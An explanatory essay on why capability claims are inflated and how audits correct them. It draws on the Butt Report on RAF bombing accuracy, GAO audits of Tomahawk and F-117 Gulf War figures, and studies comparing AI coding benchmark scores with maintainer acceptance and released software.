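# Why demonstrated capability claims are inflated and how independent audits correct them

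## What a capability claim says and how an audit tests it

A capability claim states that a system can do a specific task, usually with a success rate. An air force may claim that its bombers find their targets, or a software company that its AI model can repair faulty code. Most such claims come from the people who build, buy or command the system, and are based on demonstrations, briefings and in-house tests. In an independent audit, a body that neither built the system nor gains from the result examines the claim and its evidence. Auditors of weapons have often had to lower the official figure, but they have also confirmed some claims, left others undecided and made mistakes. AI developers now publish the same kind of claim, and much of what the weapons auditors learned applies to those claims too.

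One audit from the Second World War is small enough to follow from beginning to end.

### The Butt Report

In 1941 Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that attacked Germany, flew mostly at night because German fighters had shot down about half the aircraft on some early daylight raids. Its navigators worked mainly by dead reckoning, estimating their position from speed, heading and time in the air. When crews returned, they told intelligence officers what they had bombed, and for most raids the RAF had little other evidence. In April 1941 crews claimed to have attacked the primary target on 80 per cent of their flights in the moonlit part of the month.

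Some commanders at least partly knew that the claims were inflated. Sir Richard Peirse, who led Bomber Command, guessed in October 1940 that between one in three and one in five of his aircraft found the primary target, depending on the distance. Three months later, the Air Ministry adopted a plan to bomb German oil plants on the assumption that half the aircraft would find their target. By then it also had photographs showing no major damage to two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen that nearly 300 aircraft had supposedly bombed.

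Some bombers carried a camera that photographed the ground as the bombs fell. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet's secretariat, to compare these photographs with the crews' reports. Butt examined 633 photographs from June and July 1941, taken on over 500 flights in about a hundred raids. These were roughly a tenth of the flights in that period. He counted an attack as a success if the aircraft had come within five miles of its target. This rule was generous, since a circle with a five-mile radius covers about 78 square miles, and a crew sent to bomb a railway yard passed even if its bombs fell on farmland four miles away.

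Butt delivered his results on 18 August 1941:

| Aircraft whose crews reported an attack | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | one in three |
| French ports | two in three |
| Germany as a whole | one in four |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | one in ten |
| Any target, full moon | two in five |
| Any target, new moon | one in fifteen |

Haze and anti-aircraft fire also cut the rate sharply, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, a history column.

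Even these figures overstate the force's accuracy, because they leave out aircraft that set out but never attacked. About a third of all flights ended that way, because crews had engine trouble, met bad weather or found nothing they took for the target. Of the two thirds that did attack, one third got within five miles of the target, which is about 22 per cent of the aircraft that took off.

The two ways of counting are easy to mix up, and historians have done it. Sebastian Cox, in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, gives one in five for the aircraft that took off, then says the proportion fell to one in ten over the Ruhr. But Butt based the Ruhr figure on aircraft that reported an attack. Counted from take-off, it would be nearer one in fifteen, if crews bound for the Ruhr gave up about as often as the rest. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force*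 (1963) errs in the other direction, giving "about a quarter" as Butt's overall result, which matches his figure for Germany alone. Neither error changes the overall picture much, but the people who made them had no reason to distort the figure.

RAF commanders did not accept the statistics. Peirse thought a force this inaccurate could not have done the damage he believed it had done. Air Vice-Marshal Carr, who commanded one of the bomber groups, objected that a crew might have hit its target without bringing home a photograph of it. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, the senior staff officer at Bomber Command, pointed to unusually bad weather in June and July and to the small sample. He also suspected that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least.

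Butt himself had conceded some weaknesses. A banking aircraft or a late flare could spoil a picture, some written records were incomplete, and nearly half the photographs were taken before or after the bombing. For those, he compared the place in the picture with where the navigator had thought the aircraft was.

Saundby's point about the cameras is the most interesting of these because, if he was right, the sample was biased however carefully Butt read the pictures. But the bias would have to be very large. If a tenth of the flights carried cameras and a third of those succeeded, the crews without cameras would have needed a success rate of about 70 per cent, twice as high, to bring the whole force up to two in three. Sir Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in 1942, later gave the opposite account, that squadron commanders handed the cameras to their best crews. If he was right,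 the true rate was lower than Butt's. The bad weather probably did reduce accuracy, but even under a full moon three aircraft in five were more than five miles from the target.

Peirse's argument depended on how accurately he knew the damage, which German records later made it possible to check. Cologne was one of the easier German cities to reach and recognise. *Toward the Offensive*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, recounts that between June 1941 and February 1942 crews reported dropping about 6,600 high-explosive bombs and 147,000 incendiaries on the city. The Germans registered 1,100 and 12,000. Local officials presumably missed some bombs, especially duds and those that fell in fields, but it is hard to believe that they missed five out of six. *German Blockade, British Bombing*, an earlier chapter, describes a similar case from before Butt's period. On a bright moonlit night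 in December 1940, the crews of 103 aircraft claimed to have reached Mannheim, but the Germans estimated that 40 to 50 aircraft had attacked.

Other checks used different evidence and gave similar results. According to the Air Ministry, about 70 per cent of the usable photographs that crews believed they had taken over the port of Stettin in three raids in September 1941 were taken more than four miles from the city's centre. RAF scientists examined navigators' logs for 178 flights in 1941 and found that on 61 per cent of them the navigator never managed to fix his position, which largely explains how honest crews could be so wrong. Postwar studies found that 49 per cent of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

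Butt's exact fractions may well be wrong, as Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, thought at the time, but Portal agreed that night navigation needed urgent attention. Despite his disbelief, Peirse asked that August for a section of scientists to study his operations. They began work in September and chose a stricter measure than the crews' word, which was the share of all aircraft setting out that attacked the target area, judged by photographs taken at the time of bombing. Bomber Command introduced Gee, a radio navigation aid, in March 1942. Against German coastal towns, the share rose from 33 per cent in the seven months before Gee to 44 per cent in the five months after it, and against inland German targets outside the Ruhr it rose from 23 to 29 per cent. These gains are modest, and they are easier to believe than the old 80 per cent because the scientists applied one rule to both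 periods.

### The six parts of a claim

The dispute over the bombers involved six elements that every capability claim contains, whether or not the claimant states them. The system was the aircraft together with its crew and its way of navigating. The task was to find a named target and bomb it. The conditions included moonlight, haze and gunfire. The success criterion is the rule that decides whether one trial counts as a success. The crews counted an attack on what they took to be the target, while Butt counted a position within five miles of it. The denominator is the set of trials used to compute the rate, either all the aircraft that set out or only those that reported an attack. The evidence for each success was a crew's memory in the crews' claims and a photograph in Butt's analysis.

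Suppose a company sells a drone that drops medical kits onto landing pads. The drone flies 100 orders in all weathers, some to open fields and some to walled courtyards. It turns back on 20 flights and drops 80 kits, 40 of which land within five metres of the pad by measured position. Its success rate across all 100 orders is therefore 40 per cent. Now suppose the company changes one part of the claim at a time without changing the drone.

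| Part | What the company does | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| System | Repeats the 100 orders with an engineer steering the last stretch by hand, and credits the drone | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Task | Counts only the orders to open fields | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Conditions | Counts only flights in calm daylight | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Success criterion | Accepts 20 metres in place of five | 60 of 100 (60%) |
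| Denominator | Leaves out the flights that turned back | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Evidence | Takes the operator's word in place of the measured position | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The changes also combine. Suppose that 45 of the calm-weather flights dropped a kit, and that the operators believed 44 of those kits had landed within 20 metres. The company can then advertise a success rate of 98 per cent. That figure is accurate apart from the operators' honest mistakes, but a buyer who needs kits delivered to a courtyard in the rain can learn almost nothing from it about how the drone will perform there.

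None of these choices is wrong in itself. A company that plans to deliver only to open fields should test on open fields. After the Butt Report, the Air Ministry in effect changed the task, and did so openly, when it directed Bomber Command in February 1942 to attack whole industrial cities, which are much easier to find in the dark than a railway yard. A figure misleads when its reader has one version of the claim in mind and its author has another, so an auditor's first job is often to write down the claim's six parts. The argument over American weapons in the 1991 Gulf War was about several of them.

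### Demonstrations, tests and audits

The evidence behind a claim can come from several kinds of event, and they support different conclusions.

A demonstration shows a system under conditions chosen by the party making the claim. On 30 May 1942, Harris staged one by sending a thousand bombers to Cologne in a single night. Cox describes him as a commander under heavy political pressure to show results, whose real audience was the British government as much as the enemy. On an average day that year, Harris had between 331 and 427 aircraft with crews ready to fly, so he reached a thousand by calling in his training units and borrowing from other commands. The raid destroyed 600 acres of the city, which proved that such destruction was possible, but it was close to useless as a guide to what Bomber Command could do on an ordinary night. Generally, one honest success in a demonstration establishes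 that something can happen, but not how often it will.

A developer's test does give a rate, because the people who build or introduce the system run many trials and count the results, usually to find faults while they can still be fixed. But they also choose the trials. When the RAF's scientists were working out how to use Gee, they had the best crews of one bomber group practise over the Isle of Man, where they faced no enemy fire. This was a sensible way to learn what the equipment could do, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting the results of a raid on Essen.

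In an operational test, ordinary users operate the system under conditions as close as possible to real use. According to the Air Ministry, Bomber Command usually worked toward such a test in stages when it had a new device. Specialists first ran trials to establish the device's accuracy and limits. Scientists then measured what average crews achieved with it in training, and afterwards followed its performance on actual raids. One would expect the figures to fall at each stage, so if a claimant quotes only the trial figure, it may be most useful to ask whether anyone has measured the later ones.

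An audit differs from all of these in who does it and what they examine. Auditors examine a claim and the evidence for it, and they need not run any trials. Butt compared records that the RAF already held, without sending up any aircraft. An audit therefore costs less than a test, but it depends on somebody having kept the right records. A year earlier, when few bombers carried cameras, Butt could have done little more than reread the crews' reports.

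### False claims and unproven claims

Carr's objection that a missing photograph does not prove a miss was fair but limited. Butt could show that some crews were wrong because their photographs placed them over the wrong area. Other photographs showed too little ground to be located on a map, and most flights had no camera. The crews' claims for those flights were unproven, but not shown to be false.

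Auditors sort reported successes into confirmed, disproved and unsettled cases. Suppose a developer reports 100 successes, and an auditor confirms 30, disproves 20 and cannot settle the other 50. The true number lies between 30, if every unsettled case failed, and 80, if every one succeeded. The developer would like to say 80 and a hostile critic 30, but both would be treating missing evidence as evidence. Of the 50 settled cases, 30 held up, or 60 per cent, but that rate can be applied to the rest only if the settled cases resemble the unsettled ones, which is what Saundby doubted when he worried about who got the cameras.

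A claimant should withdraw or correct a false claim, but an unproven claim needs better evidence. Until someone gathers that evidence, a careful buyer will plan on the lower end of the range. An auditor who writes "we found no support for this figure" has not shown that the system fails, although newspapers and rival firms may well read it that way.

### The terms of AI evaluation

Four terms come up constantly in claims about AI, and they fit the same anatomy.

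A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. It takes in text, images or other data and produces text, computer code or instructions for other software.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. It sets the task, the success criterion and much of the denominator in advance, but its tasks may not resemble the work people want done.

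A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and it can greatly change a score. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem in one attempt, a scaffold that allows ten independent attempts and reliably picks out a correct answer raises the success rate to about 97 per cent. The model itself hasn't changed, so a customer who gets it without the scaffold should expect the lower figure.

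Elicitation is the effort made to draw out a model's best performance in a test. The tester may reword the instructions, allow more computing time, or train the model further on similar tasks. Weapons tests have no close counterpart, except perhaps the choice of a skilled crew. Because results depend on elicitation, claims about AI can understate a capability as well as overstate it. A developer with a product to sell has a strong incentive to elicit hard and report the best result. The same developer may be content with a weak result when the question is whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, and a test with little elicitation will produce one. A model's failure when given a single attempt and no tools shows very little about what a patient attacker could get out of it, so an auditor may have to revise the figure upwards.

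## Deciding what counts as success

In January 1991 the US Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles in combat for the first time. A Tomahawk is a small pilotless jet that carries a warhead more than 500 miles along a programmed route to a fixed target. After the Gulf War the Pentagon told Congress that the missile's "launching system success rate" had been 98 per cent, but said almost nothing about how many missiles had hit their targets. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, examined this and many other claims about the war. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) contains enough of the record to reconstruct the figure, and shows that the Pentagon's arithmetic was correct but that it had counted something other than hits.

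### How the Tomahawk reached 98 per cent

Navy crews loaded a mission into a missile 307 times. In 19 cases something went wrong before launch. Nine missiles failed outright, and ten had temporary faults, so the crews fired them later or returned them to stock. That left 288 on-time launches. Six of these missiles never got from the boosted climb into cruising flight. GAO's *Cruise Missiles* (1995), an earlier audit, reports that five had trouble unfolding their wings and one did not shed its booster. The other 282 set off for their targets.

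| Stage | Missiles | Share of the stage before | Share of all 307 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission loaded into a missile | 307 | | 100% |
| Launched when intended | 288 | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Reached cruising flight | 282 | 97.9% | 91.9% |
| Arrived in the target area | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| Hit the target | withheld | withheld | withheld |

Dividing 282 by 288 gives 97.9 per cent, and no other pair of numbers in the chain rounds to 98. So the Pentagon's figure is very probably the rate at which missiles that had left the ship or submarine went on to fly properly. Under that measure, a missile that later crashed in the desert was a success. (GAO itself slipped on these numbers in 1995, when it gave 95 per cent as the share of launched missiles that reached cruising flight. That is 282 divided by the 297 missiles the Navy tried to launch, a count that leaves out the ten temporary faults.)

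Two later raids on Iraq suggest that a good launch rate does not necessarily go with a good hit rate. In January 1993 the Navy attacked a nuclear plant near Baghdad, and 42 of 46 missiles, or 91 per cent, reached cruising flight. In June it attacked the headquarters of Iraqi intelligence, and 23 of 25 did, or 92 per cent. Neither launch rate was better than in 1991, yet GAO put the hit rate 26 to 35 per cent higher than in the war for the first raid and 20 to 29 per cent higher for the second.

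### What counted as a hit

In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, estimated that 85 per cent of the Tomahawks had hit their intended targets. But they credited the Tomahawk with all the damage at any point it had attacked, even where aircraft had bombed the same place.

Analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research centre that works for the Navy, and at the Defense Intelligence Agency later studied images of the damage. They set aside 30 missiles that had exploded in the air above their targets, because the images could not show what those had done. GAO left out another 22, of a type whose results were still classified. Of the remaining 230, about as many failed to arrive as hit. Some others reached the target area but landed at least five times farther from the aimpoint than the missile's expected error.

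If hits and no-shows were about equal, and there were also other misses, at most about half of the 230 could have hit. The final rates remain deleted from GAO's public report, but approximate figures became public. The Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War Workhorses Suffer in Analysis* (1992) drew on people with access to the classified data, who put the hit rate at slightly more than half. In March 1996, Secretary of the Navy John Dalton told a Senate committee that the overall success rate was "approaching 60 percent", according to Inside Defense's *Navy Says Fewer Than 60% of Tomahawks Were Successful in Gulf War* (1996). Dalton's figure seems a little high compared with the analysts' finding, perhaps because he defined success differently.

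Even the analysts defined a hit generously, as "damage of any kind" to the aimpoint or to the part of the target that contained it. A missile that landed in the dirt and scratched the right building with a few fragments counted as a hit. This rule apparently did not inflate the rate much, since GAO describes the rate without such marginal hits as only slightly lower. Missiles that never arrived and damage done by other weapons must account for far more of the gap between 85 per cent and the later estimates.

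A direct hit could also achieve very little. Two Tomahawks struck the air defence operations centre in Baghdad and left small craters in its 11-foot-thick concrete roof. The analysts found five aimpoints that were either too hard for the warhead or able to move away, and another five whose function American intelligence had got wrong. They also found that the Navy had fired 12 missiles at aimpoints with only a vague objective, so nobody could have judged whether those strikes succeeded, however good the images were.

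The Navy stood by its figure of 85 per cent "successful". It declined to tell the Los Angeles Times how many missiles had hit, and argued that a missile can succeed without striking its target. There is a reasonable argument behind this. Pentagon officials told GAO that if several missiles attack a target and some of them put it out of use, the attack has met its military objective. A commander who wants to cut Baghdad's power may not care which missile does it. But this supports counting the targets put out of action and reporting how many missiles each one took, rather than calculating a success rate for individual missiles.

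Admiral Jeremy Boorda, who commanded US naval forces in Europe, told the newspaper that the success rate affected only how many missiles he would fire at a target. He was right, but that number can double. For at least a 95 per cent chance of a hit, a commander needs two missiles if each has an 85 per cent chance of success, and four if each has a 55 per cent chance. At the newspaper's price of $2.3 million a missile, the cost rises from $4.6 million to $9.2 million. This calculation assumes that missiles succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. On 1 February 1991 the Navy sent six Tomahawks at one airfield in a stream, and only two arrived. Iraqi gunners may have learned from seeing the first missile to expect more along the same route.

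### One target, one bomb

Texas Instruments, which made guidance kits for laser-guided bombs, advertised them with the slogan "one target, one bomb". In May 1991, a former Secretary of the Air Force said that hitting a target the size of an aircraft shelter could take 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam, and now took one. By the following April, the Los Angeles Times was giving these as the numbers of bombs needed to destroy a target, not just hit it, which is a much stronger claim.

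GAO also took the slogan to mean that one bomb does enough damage to make a second unnecessary. To test this, the auditors picked 20 targets attacked with Paveway III, the most advanced guidance kit of the war. The targets included bunkers, bridges, aircraft shelters and a radar site, and each had a single aimpoint. If the slogan were accurate, pilots would have dropped 20 bombs. But every target received at least two, the average was four and the maximum was ten.

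This test may overstate how many bombs a target needed, because it counts the bombs pilots dropped. GAO admitted that it could not tell from its data whether one bomb would usually have been enough. At Tallil airfield, at least seven bombs hit one bunker. Video from the aircraft showed that the first four had done the required damage, but the planners had incomplete information, or misread it, and sent aircraft back twice unnecessarily.

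The Pentagon replied that most of the 20 targets were hardened shelters, bunkers or bridges, which typically need more than one bomb even when the first is a direct hit. GAO agreed. This is a fair defence of the guidance kit, but in making it the Pentagon conceded that the slogan was false for the kind of target on which people most wanted to use an expensive bomb.

The slogan is somewhat more defensible as a claim about accuracy alone. CNA calculated that 60 per cent of laser-guided bombs aimed at bridges hit them, against fewer than one in 14 unguided bombs. The guided hit rate was thus more than eight times the unguided one, which is probably the most useful figure in the dispute. But a planner who sends one guided bomb will still miss the bridge two times in five, and a hit may not bring it down.

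### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Software also goes through stages before it is useful, and AI developers have mostly reported results from an early one. For about two years, their favourite measure of programming ability was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and writes a change to the code, which an automatic grader then tests. The score is the percentage of changes that pass.

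In real projects, a programmer must also submit a change as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, studied how often maintainers would accept changes that pass the grader. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them whether a person or a machine had written each one.

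METR also mixed in 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. Rejection therefore depended partly on taste or on who was reviewing, and holding the models to 100 per cent would have been unfair. METR divided every acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model scored 50 per cent if the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of its changes.

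After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The grader's scores were on average 24 percentage points above the maintainers' (35 points without the adjustment). Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the reported problem, which are failures under any sensible rule. METR also tried a looser criterion, passing a change if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, and the gap hardly changed.

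The conditions favored the models in one way and disadvantaged them in another. METR excused them from writing tests, which a maintainer would normally demand, but gave them only one attempt, while a human programmer would usually read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suspects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the size of the gap may well have changed. METR also found weak signs that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the grader's, but this difference mostly disappears among the models that were best at their release.

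Automatic tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so a grader that reuses them may fail a correct solution that works differently. METR looked for such cases on SWE-bench Verified and found only one among 27 problems, but OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found many. If such cases are common, METR's gap is somewhat too wide, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, partly because of its overly strict tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the other reason, which is that the benchmark had become increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its tasks or their solutions in training.

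Some newer benchmarks judge code more as a maintainer would when deciding whether to accept it. Cognition, which sells an AI programmer, published one called FrontierCode in June 2026. The best model at the time scored 13.4 per cent on its hardest part, according to *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax. Cognition chose those tasks for their difficulty, so the score is no guide to ordinary work and doesn't support Hyrax's conclusion that maintainers would reject the other 86.6 per cent of AI pull requests.

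### Code written and software released

A merged change is still only an intermediate product, since most people who pay for software want a program they can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share and review code. They compared each programmer who took up an AI tool with a similar one who had been about as active a year earlier, before the newer tools spread. They did this for tools that complete a line as the programmer types, for agents that work alongside the programmer, and for agents that work alone on an assigned task. The combined effects of all three depend heavily on what one counts:

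| Weekly output | After adoption, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the first row and a sceptic the last. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work at each later stage. People have to review the code, integrate it and decide whether it is ready, and extra code does not make them faster. In their model, code and human effort substitute for each other so poorly that a team needs them in nearly fixed proportions.

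The comparison between the rows is a little rough. Agents that work alone can't publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues report no effect of these agents on releases, and the 1.3 comes entirely from the other tools. Without those agents the multiple for commits would be about 2.4, still well above 1.3. Releases also lag behind the code that goes into them, and the main estimates cover only weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, the researchers looked at Docker, a programming tool without AI, whose adopters made 23 per cent more commits in the long run. This is much less than the rise for the AI agents but close to the whole effect on releases, so the 1.3 may be less secure than the 2.8.

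Demirer and colleagues then examined whether anyone used the new software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings went from 79 to 86 per cent. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may have only so much attention and good apps may take longer than three months to find an audience, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

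A study of a single company gives a more favourable result at one of the middle stages. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records for 802 developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the increase was slightly larger on the firm's own measure, so it met its target. The study attributes a smaller increase, of about one and a half times, to the AI tools, because some of the growth came in months when output was rising across the whole company.

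When a target is public, people may try to meet it without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues checked for this and found that the median pull request had instead grown from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes also increased more than routine maintenance did, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. So the developers were producing more code, although the researchers concede that none of these checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

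The meaning of "merged" did change. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the firm handed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Approval in April 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of good code than approval in early 2025, and the firm's measure could not capture the difference. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that share would not reflect faults that build up slowly.

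The two studies are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Both found a large increase in pull requests. Demirer and colleagues found a much smaller increase in releases, which He and colleagues did not measure. The firm did double its merged pull requests, as it claimed, but that does not prove that its productivity doubled.

### Choosing a measure

What counts as success should depend on the decision the result will inform. The 98 per cent figure would have suited an engineer deciding whether the Tomahawk's booster needed work. An admiral planning a strike needed to know the chance that a missile assigned to a target would do the required damage. A manager with overworked reviewers should care about acceptable changes per hour of review. Someone worried about attackers using AI to break into computer networks should ask whether any of a hundred attempts succeeds, because an attacker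 needs only one success.

The next step is to write down the criterion before the test, in enough detail that two people would score the same trial the same way. In the June 1993 raid, three of the 23 Tomahawks flew as programmed but missed because a fault in the planning software had given them the wrong coordinates. GAO counted them as misses and noted that the success rate would otherwise be 12 per cent higher. Either choice is defensible, depending on whether the claim covers the missile alone or also its planning system. But someone who chooses after seeing the results will be tempted to favour the system, much as the F-117 stealth bomber's wing dropped its strict peacetime definition of a hit once the war began. It also helps to try the criterion on work already known to be good. If METR had not done this with 47 human changes, it would have reported a gap of 35 points and attributed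 all of it to the models.

Finally, whoever publishes the result should report the intermediate stages. Suppose a firm assigns 200 bugs to an AI agent and decides beforehand to count a fix as a success if a human maintainer merges it and it is still in place 60 days later.

| Stage | Bugs | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the agent | 200 | 100% |
| Agent submits a change | 190 | 95% |
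| Change passes the automatic tests | 150 | 75% |
| Maintainer merges it | 80 | 40% |
| Still in place after 60 days | 76 | 38% |

The agent's vendor could honestly advertise 95 per cent as either the share of bugs on which the agent submitted a change or the share of merged changes that lasted. A manager deciding how many programmers to keep on bug fixing needs the 38 per cent. The whole table gives both of them the figure they need, and the firm can see that it loses more changes at review than at any other stage, with 70 that passed the tests going no further. If the firm later lets an AI reviewer approve changes, it should start a new table, because the fourth row will no longer measure the same thing.

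## Recomputing a success rate

An auditor can change a success rate a great deal by questioning its numerator or its denominator. GAO questioned both for the F-117, an American aircraft whose shape and coating make it hard to detect by radar. In the Gulf War, F-117s flew only at night and dropped laser-guided bombs. The Pentagon told Congress that 80 per cent of these bombs had hit their targets, and Lockheed, the main contractor, called that accuracy unprecedented. GAO calculated a rate of 41 to 60 per cent, but it used a different denominator and did not say so in its covering letter.

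### The recorded hits

The Pentagon counted 1,634 hits from 2,040 bombs, which is 80.1 per cent. Other Air Force offices reported slightly higher totals, from 1,659 to 1,669 hits. The Air Force history office reported the most hits but the lowest rate, 75 per cent, so it must have divided by about 2,200. GAO looked beyond these summaries to the database of the 37th Tactical Fighter Wing, which flew the aircraft.

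Each F-117 recorded the infrared picture that its pilot saw while aiming the laser. After each night's missions, the wing's analysts watched the tapes and recorded each bomb as a hit or a miss, sometimes with a distance or a remark. In peacetime training, they had scored a bomb as a gross error if it landed more than three feet from its aimpoint, and as a miss if it had no video. During the war, however, the wing counted a bomb as a hit if its officials thought the bomb had probably hurt the enemy. For example, a bomb that missed its bunker in an ammunition depot but struck a nearby bunker counted as a hit.

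One of the wing's former intelligence officers defended the change by pointing out that a bomb four feet from a radar will still do its job. This is reasonable, but the Air Force's published account of the war said that a pilot who hit the right building in the wrong spot was given a miss. The public therefore heard a score calculated under the looser rule, along with a description of the stricter one.

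GAO then looked for recorded hits that the database itself gave some reason to doubt.

| Recorded F-117 hits | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded hits | 1,677 | 100% |
| Measured distance between aimpoint and impact | 360 | 21.5% |
| No video | 96 | 5.7% |
| Faulty tape, or impact not on the tape | 69 | 4.1% |
| Analyst's remark that conflicts with a hit | 49 | 2.9% |
| At least one of these problems | 535 | 31.9% |
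| None of these problems | 1,142 | 68.1% |

The four kinds of problem add up to 574, not 535, because some hits had more than one. If all 535 doubtful hits were misses, 1,142 of the 2,040 bombs hit, or 56 per cent. GAO puts the lower bound at about 55 per cent, perhaps because it multiplied the official 80 per cent by 68.1 per cent. It therefore gives a range of 55 to 80 per cent for the share of dropped bombs that hit.

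Where the true rate falls in this range depends mostly on the 360 bombs with a measured distance. The smallest distance was about five feet, so in peacetime all of them would have been gross errors. But half landed within about 16 feet, and the farthest landed 540 feet away. The wing also recorded distances for 70 of its misses, with a median of 219 feet. So its analysts did distinguish hits from misses, but not consistently, since one of the misses had landed within 11 feet.

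The other doubtful hits are harder to defend. The analysts had noted beside some of them that the bomb was a dud or had struck the wrong bunker. The wing's wartime intelligence chief told GAO that a near miss could reasonably count as a hit, but not a claim whose tape failed to show the impact. The wing took the pilot's word for the 96 hits with no tape. Air Force analysts trusted other pilots much less. They credited A-10 pilots with one tank for every three they claimed, and F-111F pilots with one for every two.

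GAO thought the records too poor to support a single figure. Some tapes were missing or mislabelled, and crews had recorded over others. But its table does allow a rough estimate. Throwing out the hits with no tape, no visible impact or a conflicting remark removes between 175 and 214 hits, allowing for overlaps, and lowers the rate to 72 to 74 per cent. Also throwing out the farther half of the measured bombs lowers it to 63 to 65 per cent. About two thirds seems a fair estimate for targets that a bomb can damage from 16 feet away. The rate would be lower for a hardened bunker.

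### The strikes on which no bomb fell

Like Butt's, all these rates leave out aircraft that never dropped a bomb. The wing planned 2,271 primary strikes, each assigning one aircraft to put one or more bombs on one aimpoint. Pilots dropped nothing on 569 of them: 412 because of bad weather, 140 because of aborts in the air, and 17 because of aborts on the ground. An F-117 released a bomb on the other 1,702 planned strikes, or 74.9 per cent.

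A planner needs to know the chance that sending an aircraft leads to a hit, so GAO multiplied the release rate by the hit rate. At the low end, 0.749 × 0.55 is 0.41, and at the high end, 0.749 × 0.80 is 0.60.

| Denominator | Counting only undisputed hits | Counting all official hits |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped | 55% | 80% |
| Planned strikes | 41% | 60% |

The multiplication slightly understates the aircraft's success rate. Pilots dropped 2,040 bombs, and if they dropped all of them during the 1,702 completed strikes, some strikes had a second chance to hit. If each of the 338 extra bombs was the second bomb on its strike, and bombs hit or missed independently, the range becomes 45 to 62 per cent.

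Weather could change the success rate much more. The cloud ceiling is at or below 3,000 feet about 9 per cent of the time over Baghdad, 33 per cent at Osan in South Korea and 64 per cent in St Petersburg. The weather over Iraq in early 1991 was worse than usual, but an air force that expected to release bombs on three out of four strikes in Korea might well have fallen short.

The choice of denominator matters even more for the first night of the war. Lockheed claimed that 30 F-117s collapsed Iraq's air defences by striking 37 high-value targets. The wing had assigned 60 bombs to those targets. Pilots dropped 47, and the database records 31 hits, 16 of them doubtful.

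| First-night measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Targets with a recorded hit | 21 of 37 | 57% |
| Recorded hits per bomb dropped | 31 of 47 | 66% |
| Recorded hits per bomb assigned | 31 of 60 | 52% |
| Undisputed hits per bomb dropped | 15 of 47 | 32% |
| Undisputed hits per bomb assigned | 15 of 60 | 25% |

None of these calculations supports Lockheed's claim to have struck all 37 targets.

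### GAO's covering letter and the Pentagon's reply

In the body of its report, GAO correctly describes 41 to 60 per cent as the probability that a planned strike hits its target. But in the covering letter to Congress, it called the same range the "bomb hit rate" and compared it with the Pentagon's 80 per cent, which counts only bombs dropped. The fair comparison is the Pentagon's 80 per cent with GAO's 55 to 80 for bombs dropped, or 60 per cent with 41 to 60 for planned strikes. Either way, the official figure is at the top of GAO's range, but the letter makes it look as if even GAO's highest estimate was 20 points below the Pentagon's.

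The error on the first page spread to news coverage. Aviation Week's *On Second Thought* reported that the hit rate was 41 to 60 per cent, not 80. *Study Finds Flaws In Costly Weapons*, an Associated Press story in The Spokesman-Review, avoided the error by reporting that GAO could not corroborate a third of the claimed hits, which is a fair summary.

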